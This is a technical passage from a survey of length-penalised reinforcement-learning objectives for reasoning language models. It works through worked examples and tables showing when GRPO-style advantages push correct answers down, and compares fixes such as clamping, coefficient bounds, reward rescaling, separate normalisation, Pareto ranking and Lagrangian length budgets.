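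All-wrong groups were probably infrequent in these runs. At 20% accuracy, only 2.8% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer. Mixed groups also put some pressure on the model to shorten wrong answers, but the strength of that pressure depends on the coefficient β. At 70% accuracy the standard deviation is about 0.46, so a β of 0.01 changes a wrong answer's advantage by at most 0.02. But on problems that the model never solves, every group is all wrong, and an ungated penalty only teaches the model to write shorter answers.

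Penalties with a yes-or-no threshold were stable in these experiments, even when they applied to wrong answers. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the threshold's zero gradient, but GRPO never differentiates the reward with respect to length. A more likely reason is that once all the wrong answers are on the same side of the threshold, their rewards are equal, so the penalty no longer favours some lengths over others.

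### Correct answers below the group mean

In the earlier example from *DRPO*, a penalty makes a correct answer's advantage negative. The example has six responses, and only the three correct ones are penalised.

| Response | Tokens | Reward with penalty | Advantage without penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | 0.73 | +1 | +1.58 |
| Correct | 2,500 | 0.60 | +1 | +1.15 |
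| Correct | 4,000 | 0.20 | +1 | −0.18 |
| Wrong (three responses) | 2,800 to 3,800 | 0 | −1 | −0.85 |

The paper reports that the 4,000-token answer moves from 1 to −0.17, but the 1 is calculated with the population standard deviation and the −0.17 with the sample standard deviation. The answer moves from 1 to −0.18 if both values use the population version, and from 0.91 to −0.17 if both use the sample version.

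The 4,000-token answer gets a reward of 0.20, more than any wrong answer, but its advantage is negative because the group mean is 0.255. Removing the division by the standard deviation would not change the sign, which depends only on whether the reward is above or below the mean. Switching to RLOO, which compares each response with the mean of the others, would not change it either, because that mean is 0.266.

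*GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that adding other rewards to correctness can give a correct response a negative advantage. This happens exactly when the lowest reward for a correct response is below the group mean. The paper gives a narrower condition, that correct responses earn less on average than the whole group, and presents it as necessary and sufficient, but it is only sufficient. In *DRPO*'s example, the correct answers average 0.51, twice the group mean, and one of them still gets a negative advantage.

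The difference matters in practice because correct answers can average less than the group only if they average less than wrong ones. A developer who relied on the stated condition would therefore consider any reward safe if it ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

Yan and colleagues also tested such a mixed reward on an 8-billion-parameter model that writes machine-checked proofs. Adding scores for brevity and for avoiding repetition lowered its pass rate on the MiniF2F benchmark from 84.8% to 83.2%. It solved 59 problems instead of 61 on MathOlympiadBench and 24 instead of 27 on PutnamBench, while its proofs became shorter on all three benchmarks. These losses are small, and negative advantages on correct proofs may not be the only cause. The reward gave correctness, brevity and avoiding repetition equal weight, and failed proofs could still score on the last two, so a short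 failed proof could receive a higher reward than a long valid one.

A formula shows when the sign changes. Let p be the fraction of the group that is correct and c̄ the mean cost of the correct answers. If a correct answer earns 1 − λc and a wrong one earns 0, a correct answer's distance from the group mean is

(1 − p)(1 − λc̄) − λ(c − c̄).

The term on the left is the answer's gain from being correct while others in its group are wrong. The term on the right compares its cost with that of the other correct answers. As the model gets better at solving a problem, p approaches 1 and the gain from correctness approaches zero, but the cost comparison does not shrink.

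Peng and colleagues derive the same quantity in the form (1 − p) − λ(c − p × c̄). They conclude that wrong answers exaggerate the penalty, because a correct answer's length is compared with p × c̄ instead of c̄. That is true of the cost term, but wrong answers also lower the group mean. Their overall effect is to raise the advantage of every correct answer, provided that correct answers earn a positive reward on average. A correct answer's advantage is therefore most likely to turn negative on problems that the model nearly always solves.

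### The pass rate at which the sign flips

*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), the technical report on a pair of small language models called Metis-1.6, gives the exact threshold for a simple reward. A correct answer earns 1 if it is no longer than the median correct answer in its group and 0.5 if it is longer. A wrong answer earns 0.

Half the correct answers earn 1 and half earn 0.5, so they average 0.75, and the whole group averages 0.75p. A long correct answer falls below that when 0.5 < 0.75p, that is, when

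p > 2/3.

In a group of 16, long correct answers get a negative advantage only when at least 11 answers are correct. With 10 correct, the mean reward is 0.47, so the long correct answers, which earn 0.5, are still above it. With 11 correct, the answer of median length counts as short, so six answers earn 1 and five earn 0.5. This raises the mean to 0.53, which puts all five long answers below it.

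More generally, if the penalty is λ and a fraction s of the correct answers escapes it, the threshold is (1 − λ)/(1 − λ(1 − s)). With a median split:

| λ | Threshold | Correct answers needed in a group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.7% | 16 |
| 0.25 | 85.7% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 11 |
| 0.75 | 40.0% | 7 |

A smaller penalty raises the threshold but never to 100%, because when every answer in a group is correct and their costs differ, at least one must score below the mean. Li and colleagues make the same point about their multiplicative reward. They say it also holds when nearly all the answers are correct, however weak the penalty. But their proof uses the mean of the correct answers as the group mean, which is exact only when no answer is wrong. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, for example, a weak enough penalty leaves every correct answer above the mean.

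Under their reward, the length at which a correct answer's advantage turns negative falls quickly as more of the group is correct. At the strength they chose for training (α = 0.33), that length is about five times the average when half the group is correct, and about 1.27 times the average when 15 of 16 answers are correct.

### The Metis training record

Vollmer used the median-split reward to train a reasoning specialist from the larger Metis model, which has 10.2 billion parameters. The specialist's scores rose and then fell on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and HMMT, a student mathematics competition.

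| Training step | GPQA Diamond | Median tokens on GPQA Diamond | HMMT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 35.86% | 978 | 12.12% |
| 40 | 43.94% | 1,122 | 36.36% |
| 50 | 41.41% | 1,002 | 42.42% |
| 78 | 34.34% | 676 | 24.24% |

By step 78 the mean pass rate had exceeded 56.7%, and Vollmer writes that the groups with high pass rates were now above the two-thirds threshold. He blames the decline on negative advantages for valid solutions of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens. He argues that short reasoning itself was not the problem, since the model did well at step 40 with a median of 1,122 tokens.

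That explanation fits the derivation, but the record is not enough to confirm it. The mean of 56.7% is below the two-thirds threshold. Many groups could still have been above it, but Vollmer does not say how many were, or how many correct answers received a negative advantage. The median response became 40% shorter between steps 40 and 78. A reward that favours short answers can shorten them without any negative advantages, and 676 tokens may be too few for these questions.

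There was also only one run. Vollmer later stopped giving correct answers negative advantages, but did not retrain this specialist that way. The test sets are small. The drop on GPQA Diamond is 19 questions out of 198, about two standard errors if the two scores are independent, and one HMMT problem is worth 3 points. A controlled test would continue training from step 40 several times with the negative advantages and several times without, then compare accuracy at equal lengths.

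### When a correct answer should become less likely

A negative advantage on a correct answer is sometimes what the developer wants. If the model can reliably solve a problem in 500 tokens, training should make its 15,000-token solution to the same problem less likely.

Much of the reasoning that models write seems to be unnecessary. Chang and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 39.8% of its reasoning in correct responses, and 42.5% in wrong ones, after first reaching its final answer. Most of this was repeated checking. On MATH500, the first complete answer matched the final one 95.8% of the time. But all tokens in a response share its advantage, so an update against a long correct solution also makes the derivation that produced the answer less likely.

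The update does harm if the shorter answers in the group were correct by luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time and is nearly always short. The verifier accepts a correct guess, and the length penalty then favours it over an answer the model worked out.

The penalty can do harm even when the short solution is sound, because some of the probability that the long solution loses can go to wrong answers. Suppose the policy gives a long correct solution 73% of the time, a short correct one 25% and a wrong answer 2%. Vollmer's rewards for them are 0.5, 1 and 0, which average 0.615. The long solution is 0.115 below that average and the wrong answer is 0.615 below it, but the policy samples the long solution so much more often that, in total, the update pushes it down about seven times as hard.

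If the policy is three adjustable scores, one for each kind of answer, an average update with a step size of 1 changes the probabilities to 69.5%, 28.5% and 2.04%. The wrong answer becomes slightly more likely even though it had the lowest advantage. With further updates, the short solution becomes dominant and the wrong answer becomes less likely, so the loss of accuracy on this problem is small and temporary. But a language model uses the same weights for every problem. If it learns on easy problems to skip steps that it needs on hard ones, its accuracy on the hard ones may not recover.

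## Keeping correct answers from being pushed down

Several methods change the reward or the advantage so that a long correct answer no longer gets a negative advantage. The earlier example group from *DRPO* can be used to compare them. Its three correct answers have 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens. Length penalties of 0.27, 0.4 and 0.8 reduce their rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The three wrong answers have 2,800, 3,200 and 3,800 tokens, and each gets a reward of 0.

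| Change to the calculation | Correct, 2,000 tokens | Correct, 2,500 tokens | Correct, 4,000 tokens | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | +1.58 | +1.15 | −0.18 | −0.85 |
| Clamp correct answers at zero | +1.58 | +1.15 | 0 | −0.85 |
| Raise correct answers to the smallest positive advantage | +1.58 | +1.15 | +1.15 | −0.85 |
| Lower the coefficient from 1 to 0.90 | +1.52 | +1.15 | 0 | −0.89 |
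| Rescale the reward by relative length | +1.13 | +1.04 | +0.81 | −1.00 |
| Leave out the standard deviation | +0.475 | +0.345 | −0.055 | −0.255 |
| Normalise separately, length as a penalty | +0.91 | +0.47 | −0.90 | −0.16 |
| Normalise separately, length as a bonus | +2.58 | +2.15 | +0.82 | −1.85 |

The scales differ between rows, so the signs and the order within a row matter more than the sizes.

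### Clamping the advantage

The simplest fix is a clamp, which Vollmer adds in one line of code. If a correct answer has a negative advantage, the clamp sets that advantage to zero. The update then ignores the 4,000-token answer and treats the other five as before.

The clamp removes the direct push against long correct answers, but they can still become less likely, because the update raises the probability of shorter answers and probabilities add up to 1. The earlier example policy gives a long correct solution 73% of the time, a short correct one 25% and a wrong answer 2%. One update lowers the long solution to 69.5% without the clamp and 70.4% with it, so the clamp prevents only about a quarter of the loss in this example. The wrong answer still becomes slightly more likely, rising to 2.02% with the clamp compared with 2.04% without it.

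*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) raises the advantage of every correct answer to at least the smallest positive advantage in the group, and caps the advantage of wrong answers at zero. Without the cap, a short wrong answer can get a positive advantage when the penalty also applies to wrong answers.

The higher floor can erase the preference for short answers. In the example, the 4,000-token answer now gets the same advantage as the 2,500-token one. In the earlier group of six correct answers, five short and one long, all six would get +0.45, so the update would no longer favour the short ones.

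*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* compares preliminary runs with and without this clipping and concludes that advantages with the wrong sign can reduce accuracy. Vollmer's clamp has less support because he did not retrain his declining reasoning specialist with it.

### Limiting the coefficient

A clamp corrects the advantages after they are computed. *SmartThinker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses the coefficient for each group so that no correct answer falls below the mean.

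The bound follows from comparing two numbers. The longest correct answer earns 1 − λ × (largest penalty). The group mean is the fraction of correct answers minus λ × (mean penalty), where the mean covers all the responses and wrong ones count as 0. The longest correct answer stays at or above the group mean if

λ ≤ (fraction wrong) / (largest penalty − mean penalty).

In the example, half the answers are wrong, the largest penalty is 0.8 and the mean penalty is 0.245, so the bound is 0.5/(0.8 − 0.245) = 0.90. At that value, the 4,000-token answer gets a reward of 0.28, which equals the group mean, so its advantage is zero. Cutting the penalty by 10% is therefore enough to keep this answer from being pushed down.

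If every answer in the group is correct, the fraction of wrong answers is zero, and so is the coefficient. All the rewards are then equal, and the group produces no update. The method therefore puts no direct pressure on length for problems the model always solves, although shortening answers would be safest there.

Hu and colleagues always use the largest coefficient that the bound allows, so the overall size of the penalties cancels out. Penalties of 0.0027, 0.004 and 0.008 would raise the coefficient to 90 and produce the same advantages. The bound keeps correct answers from getting negative advantages, but GRPO still magnifies small differences, so a correct answer that is a few tokens too long can lose its whole positive advantage, just as one that is thousands of tokens too long can.

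The penalty itself depends on an estimate of the best length for each problem. Hu and colleagues assume that the lengths of all answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and that the lengths of correct answers follow another with mean μ₂ and variance σ₂². By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer of a given length is correct is proportional to the ratio of the second density to the first. If σ₁² is larger than σ₂², this ratio peaks at

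(σ₁²μ₂ − σ₂²μ₁) / (σ₁² − σ₂²).

The method penalizes a correct answer only for each token above this length. If the correct answers vary more in length than the whole group does, the formula gives a minimum instead of a peak, and the method uses the shortest length in the group as its target. This happens in the example, where the target would be 2,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues train with eight answers per problem, so the estimated variances must often be unreliable.

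Accuracy nevertheless rose slightly on average over three mathematics benchmarks, while responses became much shorter:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 60.7% → 61.9% | 9,980 → 5,169 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 73.1% → 74.5% | 8,463 → 5,382 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 88.5% → 89.0% | 13,040 → 7,747 |

Some of these gains are tiny. On the 2025 AIME, with 30 problems and four samples each, the smallest model went from 24.2% to 25.0%, which is one more correct answer in 120. The comparison also lacks a model trained with plain GRPO for the same number of steps, so the extra training may account for the gains.

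To test the adjustable coefficient, Hu and colleagues replaced it with a fixed penalty of 0.001 per excess token. The 1.5B model then averaged only 57.5%, with 3,644 tokens per response. But this penalty is so high that a correct answer 1,000 tokens over the target earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, and a longer one earns even less. The result shows that an adjustable coefficient does better than a badly chosen fixed one, but not how it compares with a moderate fixed one.

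### Rescaling the reward

Li and colleagues call their multiplicative reward Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³. It divides each response's reward by 1 + α × (response length / average length in the group). In the example group, where the average length is 3,050 tokens, the correct answers receive 0.82, 0.79 and 0.70 with α = 0.33, so even the longest is well above the group's mean reward of 0.38.

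The rescaling is gentle because α is small, and Li and colleagues have a procedure for choosing it. They consider a hypothetical answer with the highest possible reward and average length. Its advantage is not negative as long as

(highest reward) / (1 + α) ≥ (mean reward of the group).

At the start of training, they measure how often groups satisfy this condition for several values of α, then choose the largest α for which at least about 99.9% of groups satisfy it. The condition deliberately protects a typical good answer, not the longest one.

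Even this weaker condition fails if every answer is correct and their lengths differ. The rescaling curve flattens as length grows, so answers shorter than average gain more reward than answers equally far above the average lose. A correct answer of average length would therefore score below the group's mean reward. Li and colleagues discard these groups, so GR³, like *SmartThinker*, does not directly push the model to shorten its answers to problems it always solves.

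Both methods still sharply shortened responses to easy problems. On MATH500, *SmartThinker* cut the 1.5B model's responses from 5,420 tokens to 2,645, and GR³ cut the 7B model's from 3,994 to 1,764. The brevity that models learn from groups with some wrong answers apparently carries over to groups with none.

Li and colleagues also trained a 7B model with plain GRPO on the same data, which makes their evidence stronger than Hu and colleagues':

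| Model | AIME 2024 | Tokens | AIME 2025 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4% | 13,213 | 39.4% | 14,032 | 92.1% | 3,994 |
| GRPO | 57.1% | 11,079 | 44.7% | 12,540 | 92.1% | 5,006 |
| GR³ | 60.1% | 7,923 | 46.9% | 8,582 | 94.0% | 1,764 |

GR³ was more accurate than GRPO on all three benchmarks and used fewer tokens. On LiveCodeBench programming problems, it scored slightly lower than GRPO (41.6% against 42.4%) but used 7,504 tokens instead of 10,956. The method thus appears to preserve nearly all the gains from correctness-only training, and sometimes exceeds them. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter answers concentrate the training signal on the steps that matter. They support this with sample solutions but do not test it separately.

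At α = 1, the 1.5B model's responses became much shorter, but its accuracy improved less. Lowering α from 0.33 to 0.2 or 0.1 lengthened responses without consistently improving accuracy. Using a stronger penalty than the calibration allows therefore reduces the accuracy gained from training.

### Weighting correct answers among themselves

GRPO compares each answer with both correct and wrong answers at once. *DRPO* separates the two comparisons. It raises the probability of every correct answer, lowers the probability of every wrong one, and uses length only to set how much of the positive signal each correct answer gets.

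Each correct answer gets a length reward r = 1 − length/C, where C is the maximum length. Its weight is

exp(r/λ) / (mean of exp(r/λ) over the correct answers).

Here a smaller λ means a stronger preference for short answers. With C at 8,000 tokens and λ at 0.1, the weights in the example are 1.86, 0.99 and 0.15. The weight can approach zero but never become negative.

The weights always average 1, so the preference for brevity does not weaken the total push towards correct answers. If the 4,000-token answer were the only correct one in its group, as can happen on hard problems, it would have a weight of 1 and keep its full effect despite its length.

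As with the clamp, a long answer with a positive weight may not become more likely, because the shorter answers may gain more. The method keeps correct answers from receiving a negative signal, but it still moves probability towards shorter ones.

*DRPO* compares a 7B model trained with length weights to one trained without them. On average over four mathematics datasets, the weights shortened responses by 51%, from 3,053 tokens to 1,502, and reduced accuracy by 2.6% in relative terms, or about 1.9 percentage points. Arora and Zanette's penalty shortened responses by 38% and reduced relative accuracy by 7.1%. The two methods also use different optimisers, so the weights may not explain all of *DRPO*'s advantage.

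The accuracy loss was smallest on easy problems. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model used 77% fewer tokens and lost 1.1% of its accuracy. Losses grew with difficulty for every method tested, including *DRPO*. Harder problems need longer reasoning, and giving each correct answer a positive learning signal does not stop the model from learning to reason too briefly. On logic puzzles, however, responses became a third shorter with no loss of accuracy.

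### Leaving out the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, subtracts the group mean from each reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing gives more weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, because their rewards have a low standard deviation. Chambon and colleagues call this a difficulty bias and omit the division for the same reason.

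Without the division, the 4,000-token answer in the example still has a negative advantage, −0.055. The change matters more when every answer is correct. In the earlier group with five costs of 0.2 and one of 0.9, a coefficient of 0.01 gives the highest-cost answer an advantage of −0.006 instead of about −2.2, because the advantage now scales with the coefficient.

Chambon and colleagues trained their code models this way and also normalised the loss by a fixed 32,768 tokens instead of by each response's length. With their collapsed reward, which requires a program to be both correct and fast, 31.3% of Qwen 2.5 7B's programs were correct and fast enough to rank in the fastest half of human solutions, about 75% more than under standard RLVR. Training can therefore succeed without the division, although these results do not isolate its effect.

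### Normalising each signal separately

GRPO adds all the rewards and then normalises the sum, which can hide how much responses differ in total reward. Suppose a group has two responses, and each can earn two rewards of 1. If one response earns neither, their advantages are −1 and +1 whether the other earns one reward or both.

GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, normalises each reward within the group, then adds the results. The response with both rewards now gets +2, and the one with neither gets −2. Finally, GDPO rescales the advantages over the whole batch so that they do not grow with the number of rewards. Training occasionally failed without this step.

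A method can produce more distinct advantage values without favouring correct answers over wrong ones. Liu and colleagues argue that GDPO is more informative than GRPO because it produces more distinct values, whether or not GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In one of their examples, three responses have rewards of 1, 1, 0 on one signal and 0, 0, 1 on the other. They write that GDPO gives these responses nonzero advantages, but with equal weights the two normalised signals are exact opposites and cancel. If the signals are correctness and brevity, GDPO gives two long correct answers and a short wrong one the same advantage of zero, as GRPO does.

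The *DRPO* group shows that how a developer writes the length signal can matter more than normalising it separately. Correctness alone normalises to +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. Written as a penalty, the length signal is −0.27, −0.4 and −0.8 for the correct answers and 0 for the wrong ones, which normalises to −0.09, −0.53, −1.90 and +0.84. The 4,000-token correct answer therefore gets 1 − 1.90 = −0.90, while each wrong answer gets −1 + 0.84 = −0.16. Separate normalisation has made the problem worse, because the update now pushes the long correct answer down more than five times as hard as a wrong one.

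The developer could instead write the same signal as a bonus of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The 4,000-token answer then gets an advantage of 1 − 0.18 = +0.82, and each wrong answer gets −1 − 0.85 = −1.85. Both the penalty and the bonus apply only to correct answers and rank them in the same order. But the bonus equals correctness minus the penalty, so it protects correct answers by rewarding correctness a second time. Adding this bonus to correctness under ordinary GRPO would also give the 4,000-token answer a positive advantage, +0.58. The length reward that Liu and colleagues condition on correctness is such a bonus, which may help explain why it worked well with GDPO.

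A lower weight can also protect the answer when the signal is a penalty. In this group, any weight below about 0.53 keeps the answer's advantage positive. But the threshold depends on the group, and no fixed positive weight protects correct answers in every group. For example, in a group with four correct answers with a penalty of 0.2 each, one correct answer with a penalty of 0.9, and one wrong answer, the weight must be below about 0.21 to keep the advantage of the most penalized correct answer positive.

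When every answer in a group is correct, the weight on the secondary cost still has an effect under GDPO, whereas it would cancel under GRPO. Correctness normalises to zero, and the high-cost answer in the earlier group of six gets an advantage of −2.24 times the weight.

### GDPO against GRPO

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, in which a model must choose a function and supply its inputs. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct. Another, 0 or 1, checked the format of the response. They trained small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps, with four responses per question, and averaged five runs:

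| Model and training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO improved both measures, more clearly on the smaller model. Without division by the standard deviation, GRPO reached nearly its usual accuracy but never produced the correct format. Liu and colleagues conclude that removing the division can make training unstable.

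A more specific cause may be that the correctness reward can vary by 6 points and the format reward by only 1. If four responses differ only in format, two right and two wrong, their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5 before dividing by the standard deviation. If they differ only in correctness, their advantages can be as large as +3 and −3. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups equal weight, and omitting this step lets correctness dominate. Chambon and colleagues avoided this imbalance because their collapsed reward combines correctness and speed in a single value of 1 or −1.

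The failed run lost the secondary signal, so it does not show that removing the division harms correctness. This is the safer failure for a developer who puts correctness first. But the task required the format, so a developer who removes the division may need to increase a small reward like the one for format.

On competition mathematics, with the ungated reward for staying within 4,000 tokens, the results on the 2024 AIME were:

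| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Models trained with GDPO were more accurate than those trained with GRPO and kept more responses within the length limit. But the ungated length reward still left every model below its original accuracy, and Qwen3 lost nearly 7 points even with GDPO.

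Averaged over all five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO outscored GRPO by 3.2 points on the 1.5B model and by 0.3 to 0.6 points on the others. Part of the gap on the 1.5B model comes from late in training, when GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 of the 500 steps while GDPO's continued to rise.

Liu and colleagues also trained the 7B model to write programs, giving a length bonus only to programs that passed every test. GDPO raised the share of tests passed on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. When the researchers added a reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had nearly equal pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses. Normalising the signals separately gave the secondary goals more influence, as expected of a method that treats the signals alike.

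### Ranking answers instead of adding rewards

GRPO adds the signals before comparing answers, and GDPO normalises each signal before adding them. POLPO, introduced in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), does not add them. It ranks one answer above another only if the first Pareto-dominates the second, meaning that it passes every check the second passes and at least one more. If each answer passes a check that the other fails, POLPO leaves the pair unordered.

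POLPO then trains the policy to agree with these comparisons. Each response gets a score proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under a fixed reference model. Plackett–Luce, a standard ranking model, turns these scores into probabilities for complete rankings. The model fills each position in turn, choosing among the remaining responses with probability proportional to the exponential of their scores. Training maximises the total probability of all rankings that respect the known comparisons.

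This gives correctness no priority, because every check has the same rank. Suppose the checks in the *DRPO* group are correctness and a limit of 3,000 tokens. The two shorter correct answers pass both and dominate the rest. The 4,000-token correct answer passes only the correctness check, and the 2,800-token wrong answer passes only the length check, so neither dominates the other. If all the scores start equal, the gradient is +0.73 for each of the short correct answers and −0.95 for each of the two longer wrong ones. The long correct answer and the short wrong one both get +0.22, so the update encourages them equally.

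The objective accepts any consistent partial order, so a developer could replace Pareto dominance with a lexicographic rule that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one and uses length to order only the correct answers. The gradients would be +0.83, +0.63 and +0.38 for the correct answers and −0.62 for each wrong one. This rule can still push a correct answer down if most answers are correct. If five of the six were correct and differed in length, the longest correct answer would get −0.45 because, as under GRPO, too few wrong answers rank below it.

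Yamashita and colleagues designed POLPO for tasks in which a response must pass every check, and it works well on them. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems with three tests each, a 0.6B model trained with POLPO passed all the tests on 44.7% of problems, compared with 42.5% for GRPO when it rewarded the share of tests passed and 41.5% when it rewarded only complete success. With a 4B model, POLPO led the better GRPO version by 1.3 points. These figures are averages of three runs.

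The same experiment provides an independent evaluation of GDPO, with each test treated as a separate signal. GDPO scored 36.5% on the 0.6B model, below both versions of GRPO, and matched them on the 4B model. Normalising signals separately therefore does not reliably improve results, even when all the signals measure correctness.

On MathIF, a benchmark of mathematics problems with additional instructions about the response, correctness competes with the other checks. A 0.6B model answering without extended reasoning scored:

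| Training | Correct answer | All instructions followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 31.2% | 5.7% |
| GRPO, complete success | 31.4% | 55.7% | 20.2% |
| GRPO, share of checks passed | 27.1% | 76.0% | 19.3% |
| POLPO | 26.9% | 81.4% | 21.4% |

In the shorter mode, POLPO satisfied both requirements most often, but it led GRPO with the complete-success reward by only 5 of 420 problems and solved 19 fewer correctly. A developer who needs every requirement met might accept that loss, but one who puts correctness first would choose GRPO with the complete-success reward. With extended reasoning, POLPO was ahead of both GRPO versions in both correctness and following instructions.

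## Constraints with a learned multiplier

With a constraint, the developer sets a limit, such as a mean of 2,000 tokens per response, instead of choosing a penalty coefficient. Training adjusts the coefficient until the model meets the limit. A limit is easier to choose than a penalty per token, but it controls only the quantity it applies to, so a limit on tokens keeps responses short even if they become less accurate.

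### From a limit to a price

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the chances of moving between states, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost with a limit d. The best policy π has the highest expected reward J_R among those whose expected cost J_C stays within the limit:

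maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is correctness.

Most methods turn this into a single expression, the Lagrangian, with a multiplier λ that is never negative:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

Training looks for the policy that maximizes this expression and the multiplier that minimizes it. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising λ lowers the expression without bound. If a policy stays within the limit, the expression is lowest when λ or the bracket is zero, which leaves only the reward. The policy with the highest minimum over λ is therefore the one that earns the most reward while meeting the limit.

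In practice, training alternates between two updates. It first improves the policy on reward − λ × cost with λ held fixed, then moves λ according to how far the policy is from the limit. In *LACONIC*, the length-control method with the clipped cost, Liu, Zhao and colleagues use

λ ← λ + η(L̄/B − 1),

where L̄ is the mean length in the batch, B is the budget and η is the step size. They keep the result between 0 and the ceiling.

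Suppose λ is 0.20, the step size η is 0.1, the mean length is 2,600 tokens and the budget is 2,000. The batch is 30% over budget, so λ rises by 0.1 × 0.3 to 0.23. The reward for a correct 3,000-token response, which is 50% over budget, falls from 0.90 to 0.885. If the next batch averages 1,800 tokens, λ falls by 0.01 to 0.22. Real step sizes are much smaller. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.01, and at 0.002 the first batch would raise λ by only 0.0006.

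Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show why a developer might prefer a learned multiplier to choosing weights. They trained a video-game character to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view, avoiding lava and not running out of energy. When they penalised violations of the first two requirements, only 2 of 49 combinations of weights gave a policy that met both and still did well at the task. When they penalised violations of all three, none of 343 combinations did.

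A penalty with a fixed coefficient can be written in the same notation. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a length penalty from a constrained problem and identifies its coefficient with λ, but never updates it. Without the update, the coefficient doesn't adjust to meet the limit, and the model can end up well above or below that limit.

### Which goal gets the limit

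*LACONIC* maximizes accuracy subject to a token budget. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces PALU (performance-aware length updating), which instead minimizes length subject to an accuracy floor.

The two agree as long as the model can drop redundant tokens without losing accuracy. They differ once shorter responses become less accurate. Take the earlier problem type that a model solves 60% of the time with 500 tokens and 90% of the time with 15,000, and let the policy mix the two approaches:

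| Formulation | Share of long attempts | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate within a mean of 2,000 tokens | 10% | 63% | 2,000 |
| Shortest with at least 80% accuracy | 67% | 80% | 10,167 |

Constraining length keeps responses within the token budget but lowers accuracy by 27 points, while constraining accuracy keeps it above the floor but uses five times the token budget. In both cases the constraint takes priority over the objective, so a developer who constrains length because they consider it less important than accuracy is actually giving it priority.

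*LACONIC*'s ceiling on λ limits how much accuracy the policy gives up to meet the budget. At the ceiling, a response whose length L exceeds the budget B receives a penalty of (L − B)/(Lmax − B), where Lmax is the maximum length. With B at 2,000 and Lmax at 4,000, the penalty is 0.2 for a 2,400-token approach and 0.5 for a 3,000-token approach. The policy therefore still prefers the 2,400-token approach if it is more than 20 percentage points more accurate than anything within the budget. If this is true of enough problems, the mean length stays above the budget however long training runs. The policy can still give up smaller accuracy gains to meet the budget.

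### *LACONIC*'s results

Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, for 300 steps with a budget of 2,000 tokens. Responses could have up to 4,000 tokens in training and 32,000 in the tests. The table gives pass@1:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.75% | 85.92% | 27.62% | 51.94% | 51.06% | 5,176 |
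| Plain GRPO | 29.58% | 85.28% | 29.64% | 49.11% | 48.40% | 3,484 |
| *LACONIC* | 34.79% | 85.61% | 31.76% | 48.96% | 50.28% | 2,462 |

The model used 52% fewer tokens and lost less than a point of accuracy on average. The average loss was small largely because accuracy rose by 4 points on Minerva. On the other three benchmarks, accuracy fell by an average of 2.4 points, with the largest loss, 4 points, on the AIME.

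*LACONIC* also beat plain GRPO by 1.9 points, but this is weak evidence that the budget helped. Plain GRPO ran under the same 4,000-token limit on a model that had been writing 8,140 tokens per AIME problem, so it was in effect training with truncation, and it made the model worse. The model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, had also already trained on this dataset and probably had little left to learn from it. The comparison shows that *LACONIC* did less damage than truncation alone, but not how the model would have done after correctness-only training with enough tokens for its usual reasoning.

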